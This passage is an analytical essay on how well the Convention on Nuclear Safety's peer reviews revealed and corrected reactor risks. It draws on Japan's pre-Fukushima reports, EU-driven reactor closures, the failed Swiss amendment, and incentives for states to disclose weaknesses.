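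The result of the re-evaluation takes up one sentence, which states that Japanese plants occupy large sites, so changes in population or land use nearby should not affect them much. The sentence does not mention new knowledge of the sea.

The report revealed more about severe accidents, the kind that melt fuel. The government wrote that Japan's layers of protection could make such an accident "technologically inconceivable". Operators had voluntarily taken further measures against severe accidents, under guidance from 1992. They had also calculated the probabilities of these accidents, but the results the government described covered "internal events", meaning failures that begin inside the plant, such as a broken pump, and not earthquakes or floods.

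For a boiling water reactor, the type at Fukushima Daiichi, the listed measure against a loss of power was to draw electricity from a neighbouring reactor. That is sensible if only one reactor has lost its supply, but if the sea has flooded the whole site, the neighbouring reactors may have no power either.

Two later inquiries examined what people in Japan had known at the time. One, an independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament, the Diet, reported in July 2012. It concluded that the regulators and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce this risk, and did not instruct it to. The Diet's commission also found that the Nuclear Safety Commission, which checked NISA's work, had told operators years earlier that they need not consider a long blackout,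 and had then asked the operators themselves to write the justification.

TEPCO knew more than the regulators did. In 2002 a government panel of earthquake researchers estimated that a great tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied that estimate to Fukushima Daiichi and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of about six metres, and four of its six reactors stood on ground at ten metres. TEPCO's managers decided to have an engineering society study the method before they built anything. The company gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a wave of roughly that height hit the plant.

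The IAEA Director General's 2015 report gave a similar account. TEPCO's trial calculations had indicated a wave far higher than the plant could withstand, but the company took no interim precautions, and NISA did not press it to act quickly. The report attributed this to a widespread assumption in Japan that its plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. Japan had written nearly the same thing to the other parties in 2010, using the phrase "technologically inconceivable" to reassure them.

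Another passage in the report looks worse in hindsight. Japan revised its earthquake guide in 2006, and operators had to re-examine every existing plant against it. The government told the other parties that this work was "steadily progressing", that operators had filed interim reports by March 2008, and that the authorities had finished their review for 11 installations. The Diet's commission found that TEPCO had put off its final report on Fukushima Daiichi until 2016 and had done none of the necessary reinforcement on Units 1 to 3. The re-examination was also supposed to cover tsunamis, but operators had left that part for the final reports. A foreign reader could not have guessed from "steadily progressing" that the tsunami check might be six years away at one of the country's oldest plants.

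The report does fairly well by the first standard, since it is hard to find a plain factual falsehood in these passages. The closest is the phrase "steadily progressing". It fails the second standard because the regulator did not tell the other parties about a risk that the Diet commission found it had known about for four years, even though the chapter was meant to describe such risks.

### The regulator's place in the ministry

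The Government of Japan acknowledged that NISA was a special organisation of the energy agency, inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. That ministry was in charge of nuclear power as an energy source, and Japan's official policy was to promote nuclear power steadily. The government argued that the separation required by Article 8 was still effective, because NISA made its decisions, or took its proposals to the minister, without the energy agency's involvement, and the Nuclear Safety Commission checked NISA's work from the Cabinet Office.

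The organisation chart was accurate, but whether the separation was effective was a matter of judgement. The Diet's commission concluded that it was not, because the regulators were not independent of the politicians, the ministries that promoted nuclear energy, or the companies, and the companies had come to dominate the regulators.

There is a small sign of this in the national report's chapter on existing plants, where NISA remarked that few new reactors were under construction in Japan and that the country's nuclear industry would have to keep up its skills by "capturing overseas markets" until about 2030. An industry ministry could reasonably want that, but it is a strange thing for a safety regulator to put in a safety report. A reader would have learned more about NISA's independence from this remark than from the report's pages on the subject.

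In June 2007 an IAEA mission also examined the regulator in person, interviewing NISA's staff and watching an inspection. According to the Government of Japan's summary of the main findings, Japan had a comprehensive legal and governmental framework for nuclear safety, NISA played a major role in developing it, and work was under way to improve relations between NISA, the industry and others. The mission also made recommendations, which Japan published. A follow-up visit was due in February 2010, but Japan postponed it until it had carried out more of the changes. A second visit might have been blunter, but the first suggests that inspectors would not necessarily have seen what the paper review missed.

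### The falsified inspection records

TEPCO had misled its regulator before. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had inspected equipment at Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric, wrote to the Japanese authorities, saying that TEPCO had concealed damage there. They took two years to deal with the case, and during that time they told TEPCO who had accused it. In August 2002 NISA disclosed 29 suspected cases in which TEPCO had falsified or hidden inspection results, many of them involving cracks. The company admitted wrongdoing and its president resigned. By April 2003 it had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

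The peer review played no part in this. When the parties held their second review meeting in April 2002, the Japanese authorities had had Sugaoka's letter for well over a year, but the public did not know about it.

Falsification did come up later in the review. One of the seven challenges from 2008 was to finish an overhaul of the inspection system that would take account of falsified inspection data. In its answer, the Government of Japan described the new system, in force since January 2009, but did not mention the falsification. Elsewhere in the report, it explained that new rules on legal compliance and safety culture followed a nationwide check of power companies, which the minister had ordered in November 2006 after incidents such as "data falsification by a certain electric power company". The government did not name the company there or describe what the company had falsified.

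The Japanese government was much more willing to report its remedy than to describe the falsification. A foreign regulator could learn from this passage that Japan had tightened its rules, but not how the falsification worked or how long it had gone on. The regulator would need those details to look for the same thing at home.

The nationwide check turned up a more serious case. In March 2007 Hokuriku Electric admitted that control rods had slipped out of a reactor at its Shika plant during a test in 1999, while the plant was shut down, and had started an unintended chain reaction. The company had hidden this from the regulator for almost eight years. Japan sent two national reports to Vienna in that time, and neither could have included the event. A national report can therefore be misleading even when the government submits it in good faith, because the government may be relying on false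 information from a company.

### Did the authors believe what they wrote?

The obvious defence of Japan's reports is that they were mistaken but sincere. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and policy body, writes that the accident ended the "myth of nuclear safety", and people who repeat a myth they believe are not lying. The IAEA's finding that hardly anyone had questioned the safety of Japanese plants fits this reading. So does the fact that Japan called a severe accident inconceivable in 2010, since a writer with something to hide would hardly have drawn attention to the matter that way.

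Scientific disagreement also gives the defence some support. Seismologists disagreed about the 2002 estimate, and TEPCO could argue that a trial calculation based on a disputed theory was not yet a fact to report to anyone. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, noted that Japan was supposed to take the same approach to extreme natural events as the United States, but said the explanation for the earthquake and tsunami assumptions at Fukushima Daiichi was "not completely clear".

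The defence holds only in part for the regulator, NISA. NISA could not have concealed the 15.7-metre figure in September 2010, because TEPCO had not yet supplied it. But the Diet's commission found that NISA had known since 2006 how a wave at site level would affect the power supply, and knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions. NISA may honestly have thought such a wave too unlikely to matter. Even then, it could have said so and let regulators from other countries with long coastlines decide whether they agreed.

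The blackout guidance episode is harder to excuse. Officials asked the industry to supply reasons for a conclusion they had already reached. This was worse than an innocent miscalculation, though they may not have been lying. They had made it unlikely that they would find out they were wrong, and after some years of this an organisation can sincerely believe things it has deliberately avoided testing. Much of Japan's report seems to fall between error and concealment in this way.

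Japanese courts disagreed about whether TEPCO's executives were to blame. A Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence in 2019 because it found that they could not have been expected to foresee the tsunami. In a shareholder lawsuit in 2022, a Tokyo court ruled that executives should have acted on the warnings and ordered four of them to pay some 13 trillion yen in damages. An appeal court overturned that ruling in 2025. The judges had years to study internal emails, minutes of meetings and sworn testimony, while a Country Group has only a national report, some written answers and about half a day.

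### Why reading documents cannot settle the question

The Country Group's basic difficulty is that reviewers have no access to what a report's author knew, and a sincere mistake can produce the same text as a successful concealment. An author could write "The plant can withstand the severest anticipated conditions" after checking the conditions, without thinking to check them, or after seeing a worrying figure and leaving it out.

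The government that writes a national report may itself be poorly informed. In Japan, information passed from TEPCO's engineers to the company's managers and then to NISA, which condensed the information on all the country's plants into one volume. At each step somebody could leave out an awkward figure for a defensible reason (the method was disputed, or the study was only preliminary), and nobody further along would notice the gap. The government could then submit its report in Vienna without knowing that the company had chosen to leave something out.

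Reviewers can spot contradictions within a report, but they are unlikely to question an assumption they share. The main clues were visible in Japan's report: the voluntary measures, the calculations that covered only internal events, and the lack of a back-fitting rule. A reviewer might have found each of these policies old-fashioned without suspecting a disaster.

Written questions are better at catching slips. In January 2023, staff at the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which had replaced NISA after the accident, found an error in Japan's ninth national report while drafting answers to other countries' questions about it. Other parties had sent 150 questions and comments that round, which gave the staff good reason to reread the report. The authority put a correction on the agenda of a meeting and published it. But the process worked because the staff wanted the report to be right. If they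 had left something out on purpose, the questions would only have shown them whether anyone had noticed.

A sufficiently specific question can do more. A state asked generally to describe its siting policy can reply in general terms, and its omissions will look like editing. Suppose that in late 2010 another party had asked Japan for the highest tsunami estimate that any operator had calculated for Fukushima Daiichi, with the date and method. Neither NISA nor TEPCO could then have left the estimate out by accident. NISA would have had to ask TEPCO, and TEPCO would have had to hand over the 15.7-metre figure or give its own regulator an answer that some of its engineers knew was false.

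Someone in another country would have had to know enough to ask. This was possible, since the 2002 estimate behind TEPCO's calculation had been public for eight years.

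## Did the reviews make states upgrade or close reactors?

An honest national report does little good if the state then leaves a dangerous plant as it is. Article 6 is the convention's main provision on such plants.

### What Articles 6 and 7 require

Under Article 6, each party must review the safety of its existing plants as soon as possible and urgently make all "reasonably practicable improvements". It should plan a shutdown only if upgrading fails, and it may consider its energy needs and the wider effects of closure when it sets the date.

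Under the article, a party "shall" review and improve its plants, but plans for a shutdown only "should" follow, and "should" in a treaty usually marks a recommendation. The US State Department read the article more strictly in 1995, when it told President Clinton that a party unable to upgrade a plant "must" carry out plans to close it.

The article also covers only plants that existed when the convention came into force for the state concerned. If a state joins, builds a reactor ten years later and lets it deteriorate, the sentence about shutdown doesn't apply to that reactor. Article 14 still requires safety assessments throughout the reactor's life but doesn't mention closure.

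Suppose the riverside plant can't be protected against the worst flood and supplies a third of the country's electricity. The government could keep the plant running while it builds a replacement, and Article 6 sets no time limit for doing so. Other parties could ask about the delay at each review meeting, and the government could give the same answer each time.

Article 7 requires each state to prohibit anyone from operating a nuclear plant without a licence. This seriously constrains power companies, but it constrains governments much less, because the national regulator grants the licence under national rules.

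Neither article caps the number of reactors, since a state that can license five can license fifty. The convention doesn't ban any type of reactor either, though Article 18 requires technology to be proven by experience or qualified by testing or analysis. A new design needs more evidence, but can go ahead once it has it. The treaty also applies the same rules whether a civil plant heats homes or powers an aluminium smelter.

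### The dispute over cost in 1994

At the 1994 conference, Turkey objected to the passage on timing. According to the IAEA's record, its delegate said that a state should immediately shut a plant it could not upgrade, whatever the social or economic consequences, because the health and survival of people living nearby came first. Turkey had no nuclear power plants then and considered itself at risk from its neighbours' plants, so the rule would have made it safer without requiring it to close any of its own.

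Governments with old reactors worried instead that the treaty might force them to close plants. Ukraine proposed that a state "shall", rather than "may", take its energy and economic situation into account when setting a closing date. After the conference adopted the text with "may", the Ukrainian delegate said that his country intended to improve its plants but would not have the money until its economy stabilised. Iran warned that without foreign help some states might have to close plants, so at least one government thought Article 6 might have some force. Iraq wanted the treaty to specify measures against a state that failed to shut a plant, but the conference did not include them.

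Armenia had recently shown that Turkey's rule, though appealing, could do harm. After the earthquake of 1988 Armenia closed its only nuclear plant, and in the early 1990s, with fuel supplies blockaded, many households had electricity for only an hour or two a day. Armenia restarted one of the two reactors in 1995. People can die from cold and failing hospitals as well as from radiation, so it was reasonable to let governments weigh energy needs. The weakness of Article 6 is that it leaves this judgment to the government that wants to keep the plant, with no deadline and nobody to overrule it.

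### Eight Soviet-designed reactors

Governments expected the convention to help with the old Soviet-designed reactors of central and eastern Europe. Finland's delegate said so in 1994, and the US State Department called the treaty an important complement to the aid programmes for those plants. Three countries later closed eight of these reactors.

| Country | Reactors | Shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Ignalina 1 and 2 | End of 2004 and end of 2009 |
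| Bulgaria | Kozloduy 1 to 4 | Two at the end of 2002, two at the end of 2006 |
| Slovakia | Bohunice V1, two units | End of 2006 and end of 2008 |

The Ignalina reactors belonged to the same family as Chernobyl's. The other six were early pressurised-water reactors. None of the eight had the full containment normal in Western plants of the period, a strong sealed building that holds in radioactive gas.

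The European Union made the closures a condition of membership (European Court of Auditors, 2016), so they can't simply be credited to Article 6, even though all three countries were parties to the convention and closed plants that others thought beyond repair. The Court of Accounts of the Republic of Moldova's *ECA special report 16/2011 on EU financial assistance for the decommissioning* (2012) summarises an earlier report by the European Court of Auditors. According to the summary, the three countries committed during their accession negotiations to close eight "non-upgradeable" reactors early, and the Union provided €2.85 billion for 1999 to 2013, about €350 million per reactor, in recognition of the burden.

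Lithuania agreed to close its Ignalina reactors as part of its bargain to join the European Union. Under a protocol to the 2003 accession treaty, it had to close the first unit before 2005 and the second by 31 December 2009, and it acknowledged the Union's readiness to provide adequate additional help (Council of the European Union, 2013). According to a 2004 European Commission text reproduced by EU Monitor, Lithuania and Slovakia had not set aside enough money to dismantle their reactors.

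The accession treaty also treated energy shortages differently from Article 6 of the convention, which allows a shortage as a reason to postpone a closure. Lithuania had a safeguard clause for disruptions to its energy supply, but under the proposed regulation on Ignalina, reproduced by EU Monitor, that clause applied "without prejudice" to the protocol's article on closure. So Lithuania could ask for help if it ran short of power, but could not use the shortage to keep the plant open.

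Slovakia came close to breaking a similar commitment in January 2009. Days after it shut the second Bohunice unit, a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off its gas, and the government announced that it would restart the reactor even though this would breach the accession treaty. The gas supply resumed, and the reactor stayed shut. Had Article 6 been its only obligation, Slovakia could have argued that the text allowed for an energy emergency.

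Outside the European Union's accession process, Russia, a party to the convention from the beginning, ran reactors of the same type as Ignalina's into the 2020s, and Armenia kept its old reactor running long after the last of the eight had closed. Both could say they had complied with Article 6 by upgrading. If they had, the convention alone didn't require closure, and the eight reactors closed because of the accession terms.

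The peer review may still have helped a little. It gave new and weak regulators a reason to write down what was wrong with their plants, and they could use foreign criticism in arguments with their own governments. The Country Review Reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot measure this effect. The accession treaties explain both the decision to close the reactors and the closure dates. They worked because the three governments badly wanted membership and the Union could refuse it. Rival armed forces have no comparable incentive to offer each other.

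Even that leverage had limits once the reactors were shut down. The Court of Auditors found in 2016 that the funding had not created the right incentives to dismantle the plants on time and at reasonable cost, and that the hardest work, in the radioactive areas, still had to be done.

### From Austria's proposal to the Swiss amendment

Austria had wanted a much stronger treaty in 1994. It favoured mandatory minimum technical standards based on the IAEA's codes, covering all nuclear installations, and a regulatory role for the agency like the one it has in safeguards. It also wanted independent experts to examine the national reports before the parties discussed them, with recommendations to follow. Austria accepted the weaker text as the best compromise then available.

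Brazil's delegate, by contrast, wanted the meetings to improve safety through education, without mandatory or punitive measures, and pointed out that beyond a certain level the cost of making a plant safer rises faster than the benefit. The American delegate said that detailed technical provisions would intrude on each government's responsibility to regulate its own industry. Switzerland advised against any fundamental change to the draft because it preferred an imperfect convention to none.

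In December 2013, after Fukushima, Switzerland tried to improve the Convention on Nuclear Safety by proposing a new paragraph for Article 18, which covers design and construction. According to the convention's summary of the 2015 conference, states would design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. The proposal added that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants" to identify and make appropriate improvements.

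The last sentence was the contentious one. A designer can strengthen a new plant's building before construction, but the owner of an old plant may have to add a bunker for pumps and generators, or find some other way to contain radioactive material after the fuel has melted. Switzerland wanted every state to judge its old reactors against the aim of avoiding long-term contamination. The Country Group that reviewed Japan in 2008 had raised a similar point about back-fitting, and Japan had responded only by explaining why it had no general back-fitting requirement.

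In April 2014 the parties decided by a two-thirds majority to hold a diplomatic conference on the amendment. American officials complained that the Europeans had ambushed them with the vote, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response*. A working group led by Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, met eight times between July 2014 and February 2015.

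### Who opposed the amendment

Dahl reported for Reuters, in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*, that the United States lobbied against the amendment and that Russia and Canada also signalled opposition. The American and Russian delegations were on the same side at a time when the war in Ukraine had badly damaged relations between the two countries.

Opponents of the amendment argued that each state would have to ratify it, which could take years, and that some might never do so. A senior State Department official compared the amendment to putting a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen, and said the dispute would distract the parties from real problems. Opponents also thought a harsher treaty might put off countries that were already reluctant to submit fully to peer review (Nasralla 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*).

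The other argument was about money. Bloomberg reported that French operators were spending about €10 billion on extra safety features for 59 reactors, while American utilities expected to spend about $3 billion on roughly a hundred. At the exchange rate Bloomberg used, that is about $220 million per reactor in France and $30 million in the United States. American companies were mostly buying portable generators and cooling reserves, and cheap natural gas was already reducing their profits. The United States also feared that the amendment would make it look less serious about safety than Europe.

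The cost figures show why a general duty to upgrade was threatening to a country with a large, old fleet. China and India were mostly building new reactors, so they were less exposed to this cost, and diplomats told Bloomberg that both had given the European plan some support. The figures don't prove that French reactors became seven times safer, because portable equipment can be good value if crews can get it to the plant and connect it in time.

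Switzerland eventually stopped pressing for the amendment. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, said in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* that many countries could not have ratified it for domestic reasons, and that some had found the duty to upgrade technically unclear. Even if Switzerland had won a vote, he said, the new rule would not have covered a large number of reactors unless countries such as the United States, China and India consented. The states that would have accepted it were mainly those that had no reactors or whose laws already required upgrades.

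### The Vienna Declaration

On 9 February 2015 the parties met for one day, agreed that they could not reach consensus on the amendment, and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* reported that 72 of the 77 parties attended.

The declaration says new plants should be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid early releases of radioactivity and releases large enough to require long-term protective measures. States are to regularly assess the safety of existing plants, guided by the same aim, and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements "in a timely manner". Article 6 of the convention already required all reasonably practicable improvements "as a matter of urgency", so the declaration is, if anything, milder on timing.

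The declaration adds a clearer standard and more to report. Each national report should now describe the improvements identified at existing plants and the programme for carrying them out. Wanner thought the principles were in places more specific than his own country's proposal. But the principles are not legally binding, and the parties adopted them to guide their actions only "as appropriate". Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* noted that they fell short of the original Swiss goal of making operators install back-up systems to contain contamination.

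Both sides had said they wanted to avoid a division. In a statement published by the Swiss Federal Office of Energy before the conference, the Swiss delegation argued that the amendment would prevent two levels of safety, because western European regulators had already decided to adopt the practices it described. Grossi warned against a "two tiered" regime, in which some parties accept a stricter treaty and others don't. Berdennikov (2015), in *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov, head of the Russian delegation*, welcomed the result because it preserved the convention's "integrity" and kept the parties from splitting. The compromise kept the same legal duties for every party and left differences between plants to national governments.

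At their April 2026 meeting, the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety recorded that national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with the declaration. Each state wrote its own report, so this is weak evidence of what changed at any plant.

### What the European Union did instead

The European Union had begun its own response within weeks of Fukushima. In the "stress tests" of 2011 and 2012, every operator had to answer the same questions about earthquakes, floods, the loss of all power, the loss of cooling and how they would manage a severe accident. National regulators checked the answers. Teams of experts from other countries then reviewed the national reports and visited some of the plants. The regulators and the Commission published the findings.

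To answer these questions, the owner of the riverside plant would have had to state the flood level it had assumed, how much higher the water could rise before the generators failed, and how many hours the staff would then have before the fuel was damaged. An assurance that its flood protection was adequate would not have been enough. Japan's 2010 report contained no such figures for tsunamis. The visits also let outsiders check some of the answers on site, which a Country Group cannot do.

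States took part in the stress tests voluntarily, and Switzerland and Ukraine joined from outside the Union. In July 2014 the Union adopted a directive that makes some of this peer review compulsory. At least every six years, starting in 2017, member states must each examine the same safety topic, have the other states review the results, and publish the findings. They chose the ageing of plants as the first topic and fire protection as the second.

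| Text | What it asks for at existing plants | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6 of the convention (1994) | All reasonably practicable improvements, urgently; failing that, plans for shutdown | Binding, without penalties |
| Swiss amendment (proposed 2013) | Appropriate improvements, judged against the aim of avoiding long-term contamination | Would have bound the states that ratified it |
| EU directive (2014) | Timely, reasonably practicable improvements, judged against a similar aim | Binding, and enforceable in the EU's court |
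| Vienna Declaration (2015) | Regular assessments, and timely improvements that are reasonably practicable or achievable | Not binding |

The directive's requirements for old plants are close to the declaration's, and both leave room to argue about what is practicable. They differ mainly in what happens if a state does nothing. Under the directive, the European Commission can take the state to court, and member states have already agreed to obey the court's judgments. Under the convention, other states can only consult with it and question it again three years later.

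The most visible changes were in France, where the regulator required each plant to have a "hardened core" of equipment meant to keep working in an extreme disaster. Bloomberg describes reinforced bunkers for back-up power, new emergency cooling systems, thicker concrete bases under the oldest reactors and special emergency response teams. The European reviews can't be credited with all of this, since the French regulator had its own powers and its own reasons to act after Fukushima. The common tests made it easy to see which countries had done less. The tests did not lead directly to any closures, because the reviewers found no technical reason to shut a European plant immediately.

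### The case for a slow treaty

Defenders of the convention say critics are judging it by a purpose it never had. The State Department explained in 1995 that an incentive convention lets countries join while their safety systems are still weak and improve through repeated reviews. A treaty that only well-run nuclear programmes could satisfy would have excluded the countries whose plants caused the most concern.

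Membership is the best evidence for this view. The convention had 77 parties at the time of the Vienna Declaration and has 98 now. It includes nearly every country with a nuclear power plant, among them Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which a European Union directive could not bind. It is harder to show that a stricter treaty would have driven states away. Switzerland and Ukraine volunteered for the stress tests even though these were more intrusive than the peer review, but both countries had close ties to the Union.

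The evidence of improvement at plants is more mixed. Grossi told the 2015 conference that nearly all parties with nuclear plants had finished or promised a safety reassessment since Fukushima, and that these reassessments had led to additional safety measures. This is a better record than the binding text alone would suggest. But by his account, operators and national regulators moved first, "without delay", and the accident alone had given them enough reason to act.

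The defenders' argument is more convincing for countries just starting to use nuclear power. Egypt joined the convention after the 2023 review meeting and is building its first plant. Its regulator now has to explain its plans to foreign colleagues before the reactors start, when some faults are still cheap to correct. But this helps only if the country is willing to answer their questions, and Bangladesh was not in 2026.

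## Was it shared fear of accidents that kept states reporting?

Every party with a nuclear power plant sent a national report for the 2026 review meeting, although the convention has no penalty for failing to report. The usual explanation is that governments fear each other's accidents.

States that read a national report want the plants it describes to be safe, because an accident abroad can bring them fallout or turn their own voters against nuclear power. The state that wrote the report wants the same thing, so it can admit a weakness and expect the other states to help.

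According to the IAEA's record, delegates at the 1994 conference argued that a nuclear accident in one country would affect others. China's delegate said that a serious accident had effects across borders and also "seriously shook public confidence in nuclear energy worldwide". Pakistan's delegate said that "an unsafe nuclear reactor anywhere was hazardous to people everywhere". Romania's delegate argued that safety could not be an exclusively national matter, because the consequences of an accident did not stop at the border.

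They could also point to recent behaviour, since frightened governments had invited in more foreign reviewers after Chernobyl. Washington records that the IAEA sent 13 OSART missions to power plants between 1983 and 1986. It sent ten in 1987 alone, and before that year ended it had between 12 and 15 requests for 1988.

### A state can fix a weakness in private

Fear of an accident gives a state a reason to repair its plant, but the state can do that without telling anyone. If engineers at the riverside plant find that a flood could reach seven metres, the government can move the generators uphill and never mention the finding in Vienna. The move makes its neighbours safer whether or not they hear about it, so fear alone doesn't explain why a state would disclose the finding.

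India's delegate came close to saying this in 1994. He said that a nation that scrupulously looked after its own plants was also fulfilling its obligations to the international community. He suggested that plants with little potential to harm other countries could perhaps be left to the national regulator and a national peer group, which would save money on reviews.

The fear of losing public confidence may even encourage secrecy. Brazil's delegate expected the convention to help the public accept nuclear power. A national report full of faults could have the opposite effect, so a government worried about public opinion has a reason to leave them out.

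Even people who would die in an accident sometimes keep quiet about a hazard. In March 2010, researchers surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, a few weeks before it exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 men. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* reports that 46% of respondents thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The crew had good reason to fear a blowout, but a worker who reported a hazard also risked losing his job.

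### When does disclosure pay?

A simple inequality captures the choice. A state that has found a weakness will disclose it if

**d × L + q × P > C**

where

- **d** is the extra reduction in the probability of an accident that outside advice would bring, beyond what the state would achieve alone;
- **L** is the loss the state would suffer in an accident;
- **q** is the chance that others catch the state hiding the weakness;
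- **P** is the penalty if they do, including embarrassment and lost trust;
- **C** is the cost of disclosure, such as public alarm, lost business or pressure to close the plant.

Suppose the government with the riverside plant plans to move its generators anyway. Foreign engineers who have dealt with similar floods would also notice that the cable tunnels can fill with water, and their advice would cut the chance of an accident by 0.0005. An accident would cost the state 10,000 units, so the advice is worth 0.0005 × 10,000 = 5. Disclosing also avoids a 0.3 chance of being caught and penalized 20 units, which is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6. The total benefit of 11 exceeds the disclosure cost of 5, so the state discloses.

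The numbers are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Changing them shows how little the decision may depend on the size of the accident.

| Case | Value of outside advice | Expected penalty for hiding | Total | Cost of disclosure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 5 | 6 | 11 | 5 | Disclose |
| The state's engineers already know the whole remedy | 0 | 6 | 6 | 5 | Disclose, narrowly |
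| They know the remedy, and the chance of exposure is 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Hide |
| Original figures, but disclosure would lead to a long shutdown | 5 | 6 | 11 | 50 | Hide |

The accident would cause a loss of 10,000 units in every row, so the state has as much to fear from it whether it hides or discloses the weakness.

The loss in the inequality also includes only the state's own loss. If an accident would do another 10,000 units of damage to neighbours downstream, they would very much want to see the flood study, but the government will count that damage only if it cares about it or expects to pay for it. The calculation also depends on what the government believes. A government that considers a severe accident inconceivable, as Japan's did in 2010, will think outside advice almost worthless.

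Washington reports a suggestion that states ignored many of the recommendations from review missions, possibly because they wanted a clean bill of health more than they wanted advice. A state with that motive would have little interest in volunteering bad news.

The convention makes disclosure easier by keeping the debates confidential, but it does much less to make hiding problems risky. Reviewers cannot visit the plant, and a state they do catch faces only embarrassment in a closed meeting. The nuclear world borrowed the idea of peer review from scientists, who have more to lose. Washington points out that a researcher who presents inaccurate data may miss promotions and grants, whereas a government that does so keeps its seat at the next review meeting.

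Publicity would increase the penalty, but it would also discourage disclosure. The US government saw this problem with the IAEA's database of mission results. If the public could see its record, a plant with a poor review might act on the recommendations, or it might stop asking for reviews.

### Regulators and newspapers at home

Since the convention does so little to punish concealment, the pressure for openness may come from elsewhere, perhaps from domestic politics. A government gains nothing by leaving inspection findings out of its national report if its regulator has already published them and journalists have reported them.

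If this is the main reason for openness, national reports should be most candid about things that are already public, and the countries most used to publishing such material should publish their reports most readily. Japan fits the first prediction because its most candid passages dealt with an earthquake that had been world news. The United States fits the second. NRC's *The United States of America National Report* collects the American reports on a public page, most with a supplement or addendum.

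The 2026 figures are a rough test of the other expectation. Judging by the names in the Convention on Nuclear Safety's summary report, eight of the 27 EU states had their national reports on the IAEA's public website by the time of the meeting, compared with four of the 57 non-EU states that submitted one. Some other states had published their reports at home, so the true gap may be smaller. One of the four non-EU states was Belarus, where the press is not free.

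Domestic openness can't explain why a closed country reports at all. But a closed country can choose what goes into its report, and nobody at home is likely to contradict it.

### Detectors, aid and European law

Radiation detectors in other countries make it hard for a state to hide a large release of radioactive material. On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, staff at the Forsmark plant in Sweden found radioactive contamination that had come from outside the plant, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Later that year, with the accident already public, it invited the head of the IAEA to see the damage and gave foreign experts a detailed briefing in Vienna.

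Radiation detectors find radioactivity that has already escaped, but they can't find a low sea wall, a tired night shift or a shelved flood study. If states were honest because of detectors, governments would report releases promptly but be no more candid than before about weaknesses. Detectors therefore help explain the 1986 convention on notifying accidents better than they explain the national reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

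Foreign aid gives a state a more direct reason to admit a weakness, because donors can only fund repairs to faults they know about. In 1994 several poorer countries wanted the treaty to promise help. India's delegate warned that a review might identify weaknesses without pointing to solutions. Pakistan wanted to oblige the countries that sold reactors to keep providing safety information and equipment for the life of the plant. Iran complained that export controls obstructed the transfer of safety technology. The adopted text mentions safety-related technical co-operation "where appropriate" but does not oblige anyone to provide specific help.

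Reporting in 2026 doesn't fit the idea that aid is the main reason for openness. If it were, the states that needed aid most would be the most forthcoming, particularly about expensive faults, and rich states would have less reason to report carefully. That may have been the case in parts of eastern Europe in the 1990s, when Western governments were paying for upgrades. But in 2026 Bangladesh, a newcomer that could use the help, left its questions unanswered, while the United States and France, which don't need aid, sent full reports.

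European law has the clearest effect on the states it covers, but most parties to the convention are outside the European Union. The 2014 rules also cannot explain why most of the regulators who answered GAO's survey in 2009 had already seen the reports improve.

### INPO and WANO

The most demanding reviews in nuclear power are those companies conduct of each other. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the American industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) found that INPO had no legal authority over the companies. The industry had created it to work alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which kept the power to enforce the law.

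INPO sends teams to each plant, including engineers borrowed from other companies, to watch how people work. It then gives the plant a numerical grade and keeps its report confidential. James Ellis, a retired admiral who used to run INPO, said it works partly because chief executives are engaged. They meet several times a year, and Claims Journal (2010), an insurance trade outlet, reported that they must attend the session on plant evaluations. The chairman of one large utility told the outlet that he always knew what was going on at his nuclear station but knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

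Operators also have a financial reason to care about their safety ratings. Ellis named insurance rates among the things that hold companies to account, and a presentation by Wallace for CSIS, a think tank in Washington, likewise lists the effect of a plant's rating on its insurance. A poor rating therefore costs an operator money long before any accident. American operators insure their plants through a mutual company that they own together, so when one of them wrecks a reactor, the others share the cost.

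Any operator could suffer for the worst-run nuclear plant in the country, because another meltdown might end the industry. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, named for this shared risk, draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how safety improved after Three Mile Island. It portrays INPO as a powerful force for change in an industry whose earlier safety practices had been appalling.

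INPO changes nearly every term in the inequality. Its experienced visitors can give useful advice, and they are likely to find what a plant's managers are hiding because they inspect it in person. Low grades shame executives in front of their peers and raise the plant's insurance premiums, while confidentiality makes candour less risky. The convention also offers confidentiality but has little of the rest.

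This required more than a common fear. Wallace says some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority. The American companies also shared a language, a regulator and an insurer, and most were then regional monopolies that did not compete for customers. Rival states have none of these advantages. A company that ignored INPO also still had to deal with a regulator that could shut its plant. The Oil Spill Commission concluded that offshore oil companies would not adequately reduce the risk of accidents without effective government oversight.

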